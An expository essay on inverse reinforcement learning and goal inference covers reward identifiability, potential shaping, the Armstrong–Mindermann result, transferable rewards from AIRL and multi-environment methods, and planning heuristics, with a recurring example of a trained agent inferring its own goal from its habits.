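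Behaviour also leaves the goal undetermined in situations the agent never encounters, such as corridors with the exit on the left for the corridor agent. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, behaviour identifies a reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in situations the policy never produces. Some researchers therefore aim to recover less than the true reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies how to recover a reward that preserves how players respond to one another, but shows that observing a single fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for this.

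### Starting from likely goals

Another approach is to begin with an opinion about which goals are likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) did this with Bayesian inverse planning, which treats actions as the output of a planner and uses Bayes' rule to infer what the planner was trying to do:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

An observer can also use the method to infer what the person believed. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, the better explanation is that he picked up the can by mistake.

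Suppose an observer of the corridor initially thinks the agent is nine times as likely to want the exit as to want to go right. Both goals predict every observed step equally well, so the odds are still nine to one after a thousand trips. Skalse makes the general point that when data cannot identify a quantity, the prior's influence does not fade even with unlimited data.

Goal recognition narrows the problem by supplying a list of candidate goals. Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2024) define it in *ODGR* as choosing, from a given set of goals, the one that best explains a sequence of observed states and actions. One method trains a separate policy for each goal and picks the goal whose policy was most likely to produce the sequence. This method needs the full list beforehand, and a long list requires a lot of training. Shamir and colleagues instead allow goals to be added later, and build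 rough policies for them by combining policies already learned for similar destinations. For example, a system following a conference visitor on a day off might first have to recognise which town they are heading for, then which museum, then which exhibit.

The goals in this definition are states, such as a tile or a town. The list of possible goals can include "reach the exit", but not "go right" or having no goal. The recogniser would therefore assign a destination to an agent that was only following a rule. An agent that assumed each of its heuristics was aimed at some outcome would make the same mistake about itself.

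### When the agent may be irrational

The methods so far assume a known relationship between an agent's goal and its behaviour, either perfect optimality or a particular pattern of random error. Heuristics often satisfy neither assumption, because they can work well in training and then fail in the same way every time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, meaning any function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

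Behaviour then rules out no reward at all. For any R, there is a planner that produces the observed policy, since one possible planner outputs π whatever reward it receives. Three of the pairs that fit the corridor agent are:

- It wants to step right, and it takes whichever step has the highest immediate reward.
- It wants nothing, and its planner outputs "right" regardless.
- It wants to step left, and it takes whichever step has the lowest immediate reward.

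Any sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour, as a planner p pursuing a reward R, has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. An agent that wants to reach the exit and plans perfectly behaves the same as one that wants to avoid the exit and always chooses the worst plan for doing so. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, the pair (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R).

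Preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs above can be built from the policy with only a little extra code, so all three are close to the minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so one cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its negative.

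The result depends partly on the programming language, since someone could design one that expresses the preferred explanation in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages that can express the basic operations briefly. They find that counting running time as well as length makes no difference. Limiting only the reward's complexity fails because a zero reward is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because choosing the best immediate step is also very simple. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the list but admits mixtures of them.

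Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a human being would be more complex than these unhelpful ones, so choosing the simplest account would give the wrong answer. A full account would have to include details such as how irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and do so more for chocolate than for wine. They offer this argument as a conjecture, and it is weaker for the corridor agent. "It wants the exit and plans well" could be about as simple as any rival account, in which case simplicity wouldn't decide between them.

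The pair with no reward is also more plausible for a heuristic than for a person. Armstrong and Mindermann call it degenerate, since people plainly do want things. But a planner that outputs the same action for every reward is a good description of a rule that doesn't represent what its action is for. If the corridor agent has only such a rule, it is correct to say that the agent wants nothing.

In a corridor with the exit on the left, the trained agent walks to the right-hand wall. An observer who assumes the agent is optimal will conclude that it wanted to go right. One who allows for error can conclude that it wanted the exit but had learned a rule that doesn't work here. Only the second conclusion would help the agent do better. An agent that assumed all its heuristics were optimal would infer goals that justified everything it did, including the failures it was trying to correct.

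An agent that guesses may do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that whatever policy an agent follows without knowing the true reward, its shortfall under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions* about what an agent is likely to want or what counts as rational, which observation alone can't supply. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they presumably share many of these assumptions.

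These assumptions don't have to be perfect to help. Skalse reports experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a less inaccurate model reduced them. But Skalse doubts that anyone can eliminate such errors, because that would require a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science.

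### Whether natural concepts narrow the choice

Ruthenis relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis to explain why heuristics should have short descriptions. Treated as a prior, the hypothesis makes "reach the exit" far more likely than "reach the exit in corridors of odd length and the wall in the others". Without a preference of this kind, an agent would have to consider an endless number of artificial goals that fit its past behaviour equally well.

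The prior doesn't separate the relevant goals in the corridor, because exits, lamps and directions are all natural concepts. An observer who is unsure of the agent's competence also can't use the prior to separate "reach the exit" from "avoid the exit", because both goals use the same concept.

A more specific prior can narrow the choice further. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* uses sparsity as one way to choose among rewards, favouring those that are zero almost everywhere. In the four-tile corridor, reward A is non-zero for only one of the six combinations of tile and step, and B for all six, so sparsity favours A. But the reward of −1 for every step is also non-zero for all six, and it leads to the same behaviour as A in every layout. Sparsity would therefore strongly favour one way of writing the exit-seeker's goal over another. The sparsest reward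 is zero everywhere, so the observer would also need another rule to exclude it.

De Font-Reaulx proposes a prior that depends on how a person's values support one another. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because almost everyone values their health. He imagines a woman named Miriam who gets vaccinated against flu. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. An observer who represents why people value things can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and can then predict other things she would do to avoid it. In a simplified form, the value of an outcome o is

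V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake and Impact(o, x) is the difference it makes to the expected value of a further outcome x.

An agent could use this structure to infer its own goal. If it also habitually takes the stairs out of cellars and the lift down from towers, "get outside" would explain all three habits, while "go right" would explain only the one it learned in corridors. This favours the broader goal. But the inference relies on the agent's habits serving its goals, and separate heuristics might have nothing in common except that training rewarded each of them.

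### Whether varied environments settle the matter

Moving the exit or the lamp can separate goals that coincided in training. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result by Amin and Singh (2016), that an observer who sees optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics can identify the reward up to its scale and an added constant. Cao and colleagues show that combining several environments also reduces the ambiguity for maximum-entropy agents. Full identification may not be necessary, since a 2022 proof described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a reward will transfer if the environments' dynamics differ enough.

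Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study how an observer might gather this evidence gradually. A system acts for a person in a series of tasks and tries to minimise how often it surprises them by acting worse than they would have. After each surprise, it receives a demonstration. This requires someone who can demonstrate the right behaviour in the new task. An agent recovering its own goal has only its old habits as evidence, and those may produce the wrong behaviour in an unfamiliar corridor.

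All these guarantees assume that the agent acts well, or errs in a known way, in each environment. Without that assumption, varying the environment doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further experiments would add nothing. Every reward still fits that behaviour. If the agent walks right in a corridor whose exit is on the left, the observer learns more about its policy but still has to decide whether it wanted to go right or made a mistake.

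Varied training, unlike varied testing, changes the agent. If exits are on either side during training, the rule "step right" loses reward half the time, and the agent may learn "step towards the door" instead. Its behaviour would then no longer fit the goal of going right, even for an observer who assumes it is optimal. Varied training can therefore remove a misleading heuristic before the agent tries to interpret it, but only if the designers vary the relevant feature. If the lamp always hangs over the door, the agent may still be following the lamp.

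### Whether an agent can simply ask itself

Unlike an outside observer, an agent can try out its heuristics on imagined corridors. This addresses the gap that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies, because the agent doesn't have to wait for its policy to take it somewhere new. It could imagine a lamp halfway along the corridor and quickly find out whether it follows the lamp.

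At best, though, these questions give the agent complete knowledge of its own policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has. If the corridor agent imagines an exit on the left and finds that it still wants to step right, it learns what its heuristic does but not whether the heuristic has failed or is working as it should.

The agent must also rely on what it imagines, and its world model may leave out whatever triggers the heuristic in real corridors. If training never included an exit on the left, it didn't shape the heuristic's response to one. That response may be an accident of how the heuristic extends to new inputs, which would make it poor evidence of what the heuristic was for.

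Examining how a heuristic works could reveal more about the goal behind it than querying it would. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his behaviour, that he will win. The call is the same in both cases. But someone who could read the program that produced it could tell which goal she had, because a program for winning money would estimate her chances from the cards and call when they were good, while a program for flattering Bob would estimate them from his behaviour and call when they were bad.

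An agent could similarly check whether its urge to step right depends on where the lamp is, which would distinguish a lamp-following rule from one that ignores the lamp. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading Alice's program helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a brain or a neural network have no names. In Ruthenis's account, the agent also has little evidence except activation strengths. If these reflected how much better one action was than another, they might be informative, as the frequency of mistakes is, but the agent would first have to work out each heuristic's scale. And if a heuristic doesn't represent an outcome, even an agent with complete access to it will find no goal, only the features it responds to and the action it recommends.

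The agent may also know that reward shaped its heuristics. It can then assume that they tended to increase reward where it learned them. Ruthenis relies on this when he supposes that the heuristics do much better than chance, and Cushman makes a similar assumption about habits and instincts. This assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but there is evidence for it. It rules out the idea that the corridor agent's habit was a perfectly bad attempt to avoid what training rewarded. It still doesn't show whether the reward came from the exit, the lamp or the steps themselves, unless the agent remembers when the reward arrived.

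Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a version of this idea for people, in which apparent irrationality is explained as behaviour that made sense in the environments where humans evolved. They object that this approach would be extremely difficult to carry out and would wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The objection is serious for attempts to discover what an agent already wants, because a trained agent's goals may also differ from the reward that shaped it. It is weaker for an agent constructing its first goal, since using past reward as a standard doesn't imply that the agent wanted it.

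## Whether an inferred goal still works when the environment changes

An agent needs to know which goal lay behind its habits only if the goals that fit them would serve it differently in new environments. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often justify the work by saying that a reward carries over to new environments better than a policy does. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. An economist who knows only how investors trade today can't work out how they would trade under the tax, but one who knows what they want from trading can. This is convincing for the investors' true preferences, but an inferred reward is only one of many that fit the behaviour, and some of those lead to bad choices as soon as actions have different effects.

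### A reward that fits and then fails

An agent is in a room M with two buttons. Button a takes it to room R and button b takes it to room L, after which the episode ends. The agent gets a reward of 1 for being in L and no reward otherwise. With a discount of 0.9, pressing b has a value of 0.9 and pressing a has a value of 0, so the agent learns to press b.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) argue in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that potential shaping can make an inferred reward unreliable once the dynamics change, and the buttons illustrate why. They add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which has the opposite signs from the formula given earlier, but this makes no practical difference because the potential Φ can be any function. If room L has a potential of 10 and the other rooms have 0, pressing b in M scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, and being in L scores 1 − 10 = −9. The total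 for pressing b is 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9, the same as before, so the shaped reward explains the agent's habit as well as the true one does.

Now suppose that someone swaps the wires, so that a leads to L and b leads to R.

| Reward and wiring | Value of pressing a | Value of pressing b |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, original wiring | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shaped reward, original wiring | 0 | 0.9 |
| True reward, swapped wiring | 0.9 | 0 |
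| Shaped reward, swapped wiring | −8.1 | 9 |

The agent should now press a, but the shaped reward strongly favours b. Under the original wiring, the agent gained 9 points for setting off towards L and lost them when it arrived. Under the new wiring, it still gains 9 points for pressing b but ends up in R, where it loses nothing.

The mistake is attaching the 9 points to button b. If they belonged to the move from M to L, they would go to button a after the swap, and pressing a would again be worth 0.9. But an observer who watches the agent only under the original wiring always sees b and the move to L together, so has no evidence about which one the points belong to.

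In the most extreme case, which Kang describes, the classifier recovers only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Fu and colleagues call such a reward heavily entangled with the training environment. An agent that adopted this reward as its goal would still be following its old heuristic.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to infer a reward that can't depend on the action at all. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains an imitator against a classifier:

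1. The imitator, with policy π, acts in the environment.
2. The classifier learns to tell the imitator's steps from the expert's. It estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as D = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).
3. The imitator trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), and becomes harder to tell from the expert.
4. The cycle repeats until the classifier can do no better than chance.

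At that point f as a whole is the same entangled reward, but it has two learned parts. h can absorb any shaping, and g, which depends only on the current state, has to account for the rest. The researchers then discard h and keep g as the inferred reward. In the button example, g gives M the same score whichever button the agent presses. The agent can therefore prefer b only because L scores higher than R, and after the swap those same scores make a the better choice.

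Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward, up to an added constant, if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. They also prove that a state-only reward that explains optimal behaviour under one set of dynamics gives the right policy under any other, provided the original dynamics are *decomposable*. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either one in a single step from the same state, and the dynamics are decomposable if a chain of these links connects every pair of states.

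The four-tile corridor passes this test only because it has a wall. From the second tile the agent can reach the first or the third, and from the third it can reach the second or the exit, so these moves link odd tiles only with odd ones and even tiles only with even ones. On the first tile, a step left hits the wall and leaves the agent where it is, while a step right takes it to the second tile, so the first tile links the two groups. Without such a link, a reward that depends only on the state can still fail to transfer. For example, no tile links the groups in a ring of ten tiles where the agent must step left or right every turn. Adding 1 to the reward on every even tile and subtracting 1 on every odd tile would not affect the agent's behaviour there, because it alternates between them whatever it does. In another ring where it could stand still, the added reward might lead it to stop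 on an even tile and ignore its real goal.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to work under all dynamics. This seems too strong if the reward may also depend on the next state, because giving points for the move from M to L also still works after the rewiring.

### Early transfer tests

In the experiments that first supported this remedy, researchers inferred a reward in one environment and then used it to train a new policy in a changed one. Because the new policy could practise in the changed environment, the experiments measure whether the inferred reward helps a policy learn the right behaviour, not how well an agent would act there before any practice.

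Fu and colleagues began with random environments that had 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. A version that let the reward depend on actions recovered a shaped reward, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than random.

They then trained a point to travel through a small maze to a target, passing to the left of a wall. For the test, they moved the wall so that the point had to pass to the right. Only the state-only version reached the target consistently. The alternatives, including a policy copied directly from the expert, kept to the old route and ran into the wall. The copied policy scored −29.9 (scores closer to zero are better).

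In the other test, the researchers changed the agent's body instead of its surroundings. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards by moving sideways. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the inferred reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. This policy scored 130.3, about halfway between the copied policy (−58.8) and a policy trained on the true reward (315.5).

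*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) repeated both tests and found the same ranking. On the disabled ant, the state-only reward led to a score of 175.51 and the action-dependent reward to 46.12, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 432.66. In the maze, the corresponding scores were −8.07, −19.28 and −4.98.

Qureshi and colleagues attribute the large shortfall on the ant to the restriction that made transfer possible, which is that the reward can depend only on the state. Such a reward can't express the penalty for using too much force that is part of the ant's true reward. Policies trained without the penalty moved violently, and the ant sometimes flipped over after a few steps. Their own method lets the reward depend on actions, and its shaping term is an estimate of how much the agent can influence its surroundings.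 It scored 348.43 on the ant and −7.01 in the maze. This is evidence that a reward can depend on actions and still transfer, although Fu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such rewards. The restriction can also hurt performance in the original environment. When Fu and colleagues used their method only to imitate a running "half-cheetah", the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted one 1,839.8.

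The results also depend on details of training. *f-IRL* (2020) ran the adversarial method on the disabled ant and could not match the published performance, so it compared its own method with the figures Fu and colleagues had reported. The two tests remained standard, and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added an ant with legs twice as long.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) ran a harder test in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* by changing gravity. They inferred rewards for four simulated bodies under normal gravity, then trained new policies while gravity varied from one attempt to the next. During training, they measured how often the inferred reward ranked two successive policies in the same order as the true reward. The state-only adversarial rewards did so in only 29 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on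 the body, while guessing would be right about half the time. None of the older adversarial methods produced a working policy under varying gravity.

Luo and colleagues attribute part of this failure to shaping and the rest to forgetting. Late in training, the classifier is trained only on imitators that are nearly as good as the expert, and it loses the ability to recognise a poor one. They tested this by saving the classifier at intervals while a half-cheetah learned to run. The final classifiers scored clumsy running higher than skilled running. A policy that starts from scratch in a new environment is clumsy at first, so such a reward misleads it early in training.

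Luo and colleagues' solution is to average the scores of classifiers saved throughout training. They also remove as much information as possible about what happens next from the encoding of the state and action that each classifier receives. The resulting rewards agreed with the true ones in 91 to 94 per cent of cases, and policies trained on them did at least as well as policies copied from normal gravity. When they didn't remove this information, the half-cheetah could still learn under normal gravity but learned nothing when gravity changed. Removing too much also hurt performance, because some of the information was useful.

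The forgetting matters for goal recovery because an agent's habits also come from the end of its training, and so show what it does when things are going well. A goal inferred from those habits may rank good outcomes correctly but still be a poor guide for an agent that has just entered an unfamiliar environment and is doing badly.

### Watching the same goal in two environments

An observer who can't assume that the reward ignores actions can instead watch an expert under both the original and the swapped wiring. If the expert presses b under the original wiring and a under the swapped wiring, the observer can rule out the shaped reward, because an agent maximising it would press b both times.

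Rolland and colleagues establish exactly when two environments are enough. They assume maximum-entropy experts, with weight λ on the bonus for varied choices. As Cao and colleagues had shown, the rewards that fit one such expert are

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state, which is the shaping problem again. A second expert with the same goal, acting under different dynamics, gives a second formula with its own function. Both formulas must produce the same reward, so the observer can set them equal for every state and action. With |S| states, this gives a system of linear equations with 2|S| unknowns. The observer can identify the reward up to an added constant if and only if the matrix of that system has rank 2|S| − 1, which means that the equations fix everything except the constant.

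This condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 for every pair. The condition was also met by two versions of a 100-square grid in which the agent's moves failed to go as intended more often in one version than in the other. It was met within a single version of the grid, too, when two experts discounted the future differently.

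No number of experts is enough to identify the true reward if the environment contains something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. An agent that can't choose between rain and sunshine never reveals how much it likes either. This often doesn't matter, because an agent that still can't control the weather in a new environment doesn't need to know. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask only whether the inferred rewards work in a new environment. They prove that every reward consistent with expert behaviour in two environments gives an optimal policy in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would rule out none of those rewards.

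The researchers tested this in a grid with changing wind, which pushes the agent an extra square in some direction. As the theory predicts, the observer could not recover the true reward. It learned all it could from four experts, each facing a different pattern of wind, and a policy trained on the inferred reward was optimal under a pattern that none of them had faced. The result also held in an economic model of a firm's investment. After seeing the firm act in two fairly calm markets, the observer could predict what the firm would do in a much more volatile one. When the researchers told the observer that the firm's reward combined three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the observer could recover the reward exactly.

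### When the behaviour is only nearly optimal

Those results assume that the observer knows each expert's policy perfectly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a small uncertainty about a policy can badly mislead the observer.

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The expert receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in state 1. In the first environment, its actions have no effect, and it moves to state 0 three times in four. In the second, it usually moves to state 1 and its actions have almost no effect, though one action taken in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. The two environments satisfy the rank condition for any β above zero, so in principle they identify the reward. But suppose the observer concludes that the expert dislikes state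 1. That conclusion nearly fits the second environment, and it fits the first perfectly, because an agent whose actions have no effect behaves the same way whatever its reward.

In a third environment, an agent in state 1 can choose whether to stay there. The true goal makes it stay, while the inferred goal makes it leave at every opportunity. Following the inferred goal reduces total discounted reward by about 4.81, on a scale where a reward of 1 on every step forever would total 10. Unlike the agents Armstrong and Mindermann worried about, this one is known to be rational. The opposite goal still looks plausible because the agent had so little influence.

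Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how much two environments differ. Each environment has a subspace of reward changes that can't be detected in it. If the subspaces for two environments point in nearly the same direction, almost the same changes are undetectable in both, and a small error about the expert's behaviour becomes a large error about its goal. The measure is the *second principal angle* between the subspaces, θ. The first is always zero because no environment can reveal a constant added to every reward.

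Suppose that both experts come within ε̂ of optimal according to the inferred reward. A policy trained on that reward then falls short of the best possible by at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

in any environment with the same states and actions, where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes this bound about four times worse. The researchers tested the idea in a windy grid, with one expert facing a north wind and the other an east wind. The stronger the winds, the larger the angle became, and the better the inferred reward worked in a south wind and in a grid without wind where each command moved the agent in a different direction from before.

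They also prove a guarantee for a single expert, but it covers only environments close enough to the original. Closeness depends on the largest principal angle, and the guaranteed performance gets worse as that angle grows.

Large constants limit how useful these guarantees are in practice. With two actions, a discount of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and a bonus of weight 1 for varied choices, two of the factors in the bound for the usual kind of bonus multiply to about two trillion. The bound is therefore informative only if the observed behaviour is almost exactly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are worst cases and that the true constants may be much smaller. They also find that the bound gets worse as the expert becomes more predictable and so makes fewer revealing mistakes.

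### Choosing which environments to observe

If the environments need to differ, it helps to choose them well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that can ask an expert for demonstrations in any of a fixed set of environments. The learner first goes through them in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. To find it, the learner calculates how much the best policy in each environment would change if the reward changed slightly.

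Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the worst shortfall across the set shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments the set contains. For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term for any aspect of the reward that matters there but that no environment in the set reveals. More demonstrations from the same set don't reduce this term.

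In a test with 100 random mazes, the learner that chose its mazes from the beginning did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave open space, the expert wanders at random, so the learner can infer that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

The team also compared inferred rewards with copied behaviour on 1,000 small random environments, each with 20 states, that the learners had never seen. Each learner had 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten environments that differed either evenly or irregularly. The table gives the worst shortfall from optimal performance, multiplied by 100.

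| What the learner did | Evenly varied set | Irregularly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred a reward, choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred a reward, taking environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learned one robust policy from varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

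Inferring a reward from demonstrations in a single environment led to worse results than copying the behaviour. When the environments varied evenly, even a single imitated policy did far better than a reward inferred from one environment. In these tests, rewards therefore carried over better than policies only when the evidence for the reward came from several environments. All the tests used small environments, simple rewards and nearly optimal experts, so the exact figures may not apply to larger problems.

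### An agent that studies its own habits

These theorems concern an observer who watches an expert, so applying them to an agent that infers a goal from its own heuristics is an extrapolation. The main difficulty is that each theorem requires near-optimal behaviour under each set of dynamics, whereas a fixed habit is near-optimal only in the environments that shaped it.

Imagining new environments doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the agent in room M has a habit of pressing b. It imagines the room with the wires swapped and finds that it is just as inclined to press b there. If it treats both cases as expert behaviour, pressing b under the original wiring suggests that L is better than R, and pressing b under the swapped wiring suggests by the same margin that R is better than L. The rewards that fit both cases make the two rooms equally good and put all the value on pressing b. The second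 environment removes the ambiguity, as the theorem implies it should, but the agent is left with a precise description of its habit and no reason to change it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, like Villin and colleagues, extend their results to imperfect experts by adding an error term that depends on how imperfect the expert is. This helps when an agent's habits are slightly wrong, but not when a habit picks the worse of two buttons every time.

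An agent trained in more varied environments is better placed to infer a goal that still works when the environment changes. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one expert who adapts as its surroundings change could replace several experts in different surroundings. Suppose training used both wirings, with a sign on the wall showing which was in force, and the agent learned to press b under one sign and a under the other. Each habit is close to optimal under its own sign, and all they have in common is that they lead to L. In a third version of the room, where a reaches L six times in ten and b only three times in ten, the agent can't use either habit to decide what to press, but it can choose a if it has inferred the goal of reaching L. This is a small example of what Ruthenis expects capable agents to do.

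The agent would need to know which of its habits belong to which environment, and to leave out situations in which those habits had never been tested. It would also need an accurate memory of how its actions worked in each environment. Rolland and colleagues allow the dynamics to be estimated, but warn that small errors can easily change the rank of the matrix, so a slightly inaccurate world model could make the evidence look conclusive when it isn't.

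If the agent's habits all come from one environment, the guarantee for small changes still applies. But the old habit will often still work after a small change, so the agent gains least from an inferred goal when that goal is most reliable. In Villin and colleagues' tests, which involved larger changes, such an agent would have done better to keep the habit. It could improve its chances by assuming that it cares only about where it ends up, not which action it takes. This assumption would rule out "go right" as the corridor agent's goal, but it would be wrong if effort or force also mattered, as they did for the ant.

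Varying the dynamics still leaves part of the corridor problem unsolved, because it can't show whether the goal is the exit or a lamp that always hangs over it. In the theorems, only the effects of actions change, while the states, actions and true reward stay fixed. In the maze test, the researchers moved the wall but not the target.

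## How a goal produces new heuristics

An agent that has settled on a goal still has to work out what to do in each new place. Ruthenis thinks it needs a generator of heuristics for this, and computer scientists have written programs that do a similar job. In computer science, a "heuristic" is often an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. Geffner uses the word this way in *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition*, following a book by Judea Pearl. Such an estimate becomes a rule like the corridor agent's once the agent stores the action chosen using the estimate and stops consulting the goal.

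### Ignoring the walls

An agent can estimate its distance from a goal by solving an easier version of its problem. Suppose it is in a room seven cells wide and five deep, where it can step up, down, left or right, and a wall fills the lower part of the fifth column. Without the wall, the number of steps to the exit would be the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, in cells, which is known as the city-block distance. The table gives this distance for every open cell.

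| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 | Column 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 (start) | 3 | wall | 1 | 0 (exit) |
| Row 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | wall | 2 | 1 |
| Row 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | wall | 3 | 2 |

Without the estimate, the agent would search outwards from the start, first the cells one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. The shortest route round the wall takes six steps, so before it reached the exit the agent would search every cell within five steps of the start, which is 26 of the room's 32 open cells.

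The agent can use this estimate in a standard search method called A*. At each step, it searches the cell with the lowest total of steps needed to reach it plus estimated steps remaining. If two totals are equal, it picks the cell with the lower estimate. The start has a total of 0 + 4, and the cell to its right has 1 + 3. There the agent meets the wall, and the cells directly above and below its current cell both have 2 + 4. The upper cell leads round the wall, and the total stays at 6 all the way to the exit. The agent therefore searches six cells if it tries the upper one first and seven if it tries the lower one. Removing walls never makes the shortest route longer, so the estimate is never too high, and A* therefore always finds a shortest route.

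The agent uses the estimate to decide where to search first, but it still has to search. If it always stepped to a lower number, it would walk up to the wall and stay there, because every open cell around it has a higher number.

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) uses mazes like this one to explain how a single mind can solve very different problems. He defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. People do this by dropping most of the constraints, solving what is left, and using the answer to narrow down the full problem, rather than by listing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones. Computer scientists call this *constraint relaxation*, or problem relaxation. For example, someone with a full diary who needs groceries first looks for a free hour, ignoring everything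 else, and only then thinks about which shop is nearby and how to get the frozen food home. Looking for the free hour is the same kind of step as ignoring the walls in the maze. A general-purpose search can also call itself to solve the smaller problems that come up along the way, since it accepts a broad range of goals.

A commenter, Leon Lang, doubted that "relax the problem" was a clear instruction, because the agent must already know which constraints it can usefully ignore. Planning programs partly solve this. In the planning language that Geffner describes, each action comes with three lists: what must be true beforehand, what the action makes true, and what it makes false. Many planners ignore the third list, whatever the problem. In the relaxed problem nothing stops being true, so an object that moves is in its old place and its new place at once.

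In Geffner's example, block A sits on block B, block C is beside them on the table, and the planner has to put C on A and B on C. One solution to the relaxed problem places A on C and C on A at the same time, which is physically impossible. But its number of moves, three, is a correct estimate of how many the real problem takes. If the planner calculates this estimate for each state it could move to and always picks the state with the lowest, it solves the puzzle without search. The planner uses any relaxed solution it can find quickly, because finding the shortest would be as hard as the original problem. The estimate can therefore be too high, and the resulting plans may not be the shortest.

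Geffner suggests that something like this may produce gut feelings. An agent that received only the number, and could not inspect the relaxed problem, would feel drawn to a move without being able to explain why. Ruthenis describes an agent's experience of its heuristics similarly. If Geffner is right, some unexplained urges do come from a goal, and an agent that had lost track of the calculation could recover a goal it once used.

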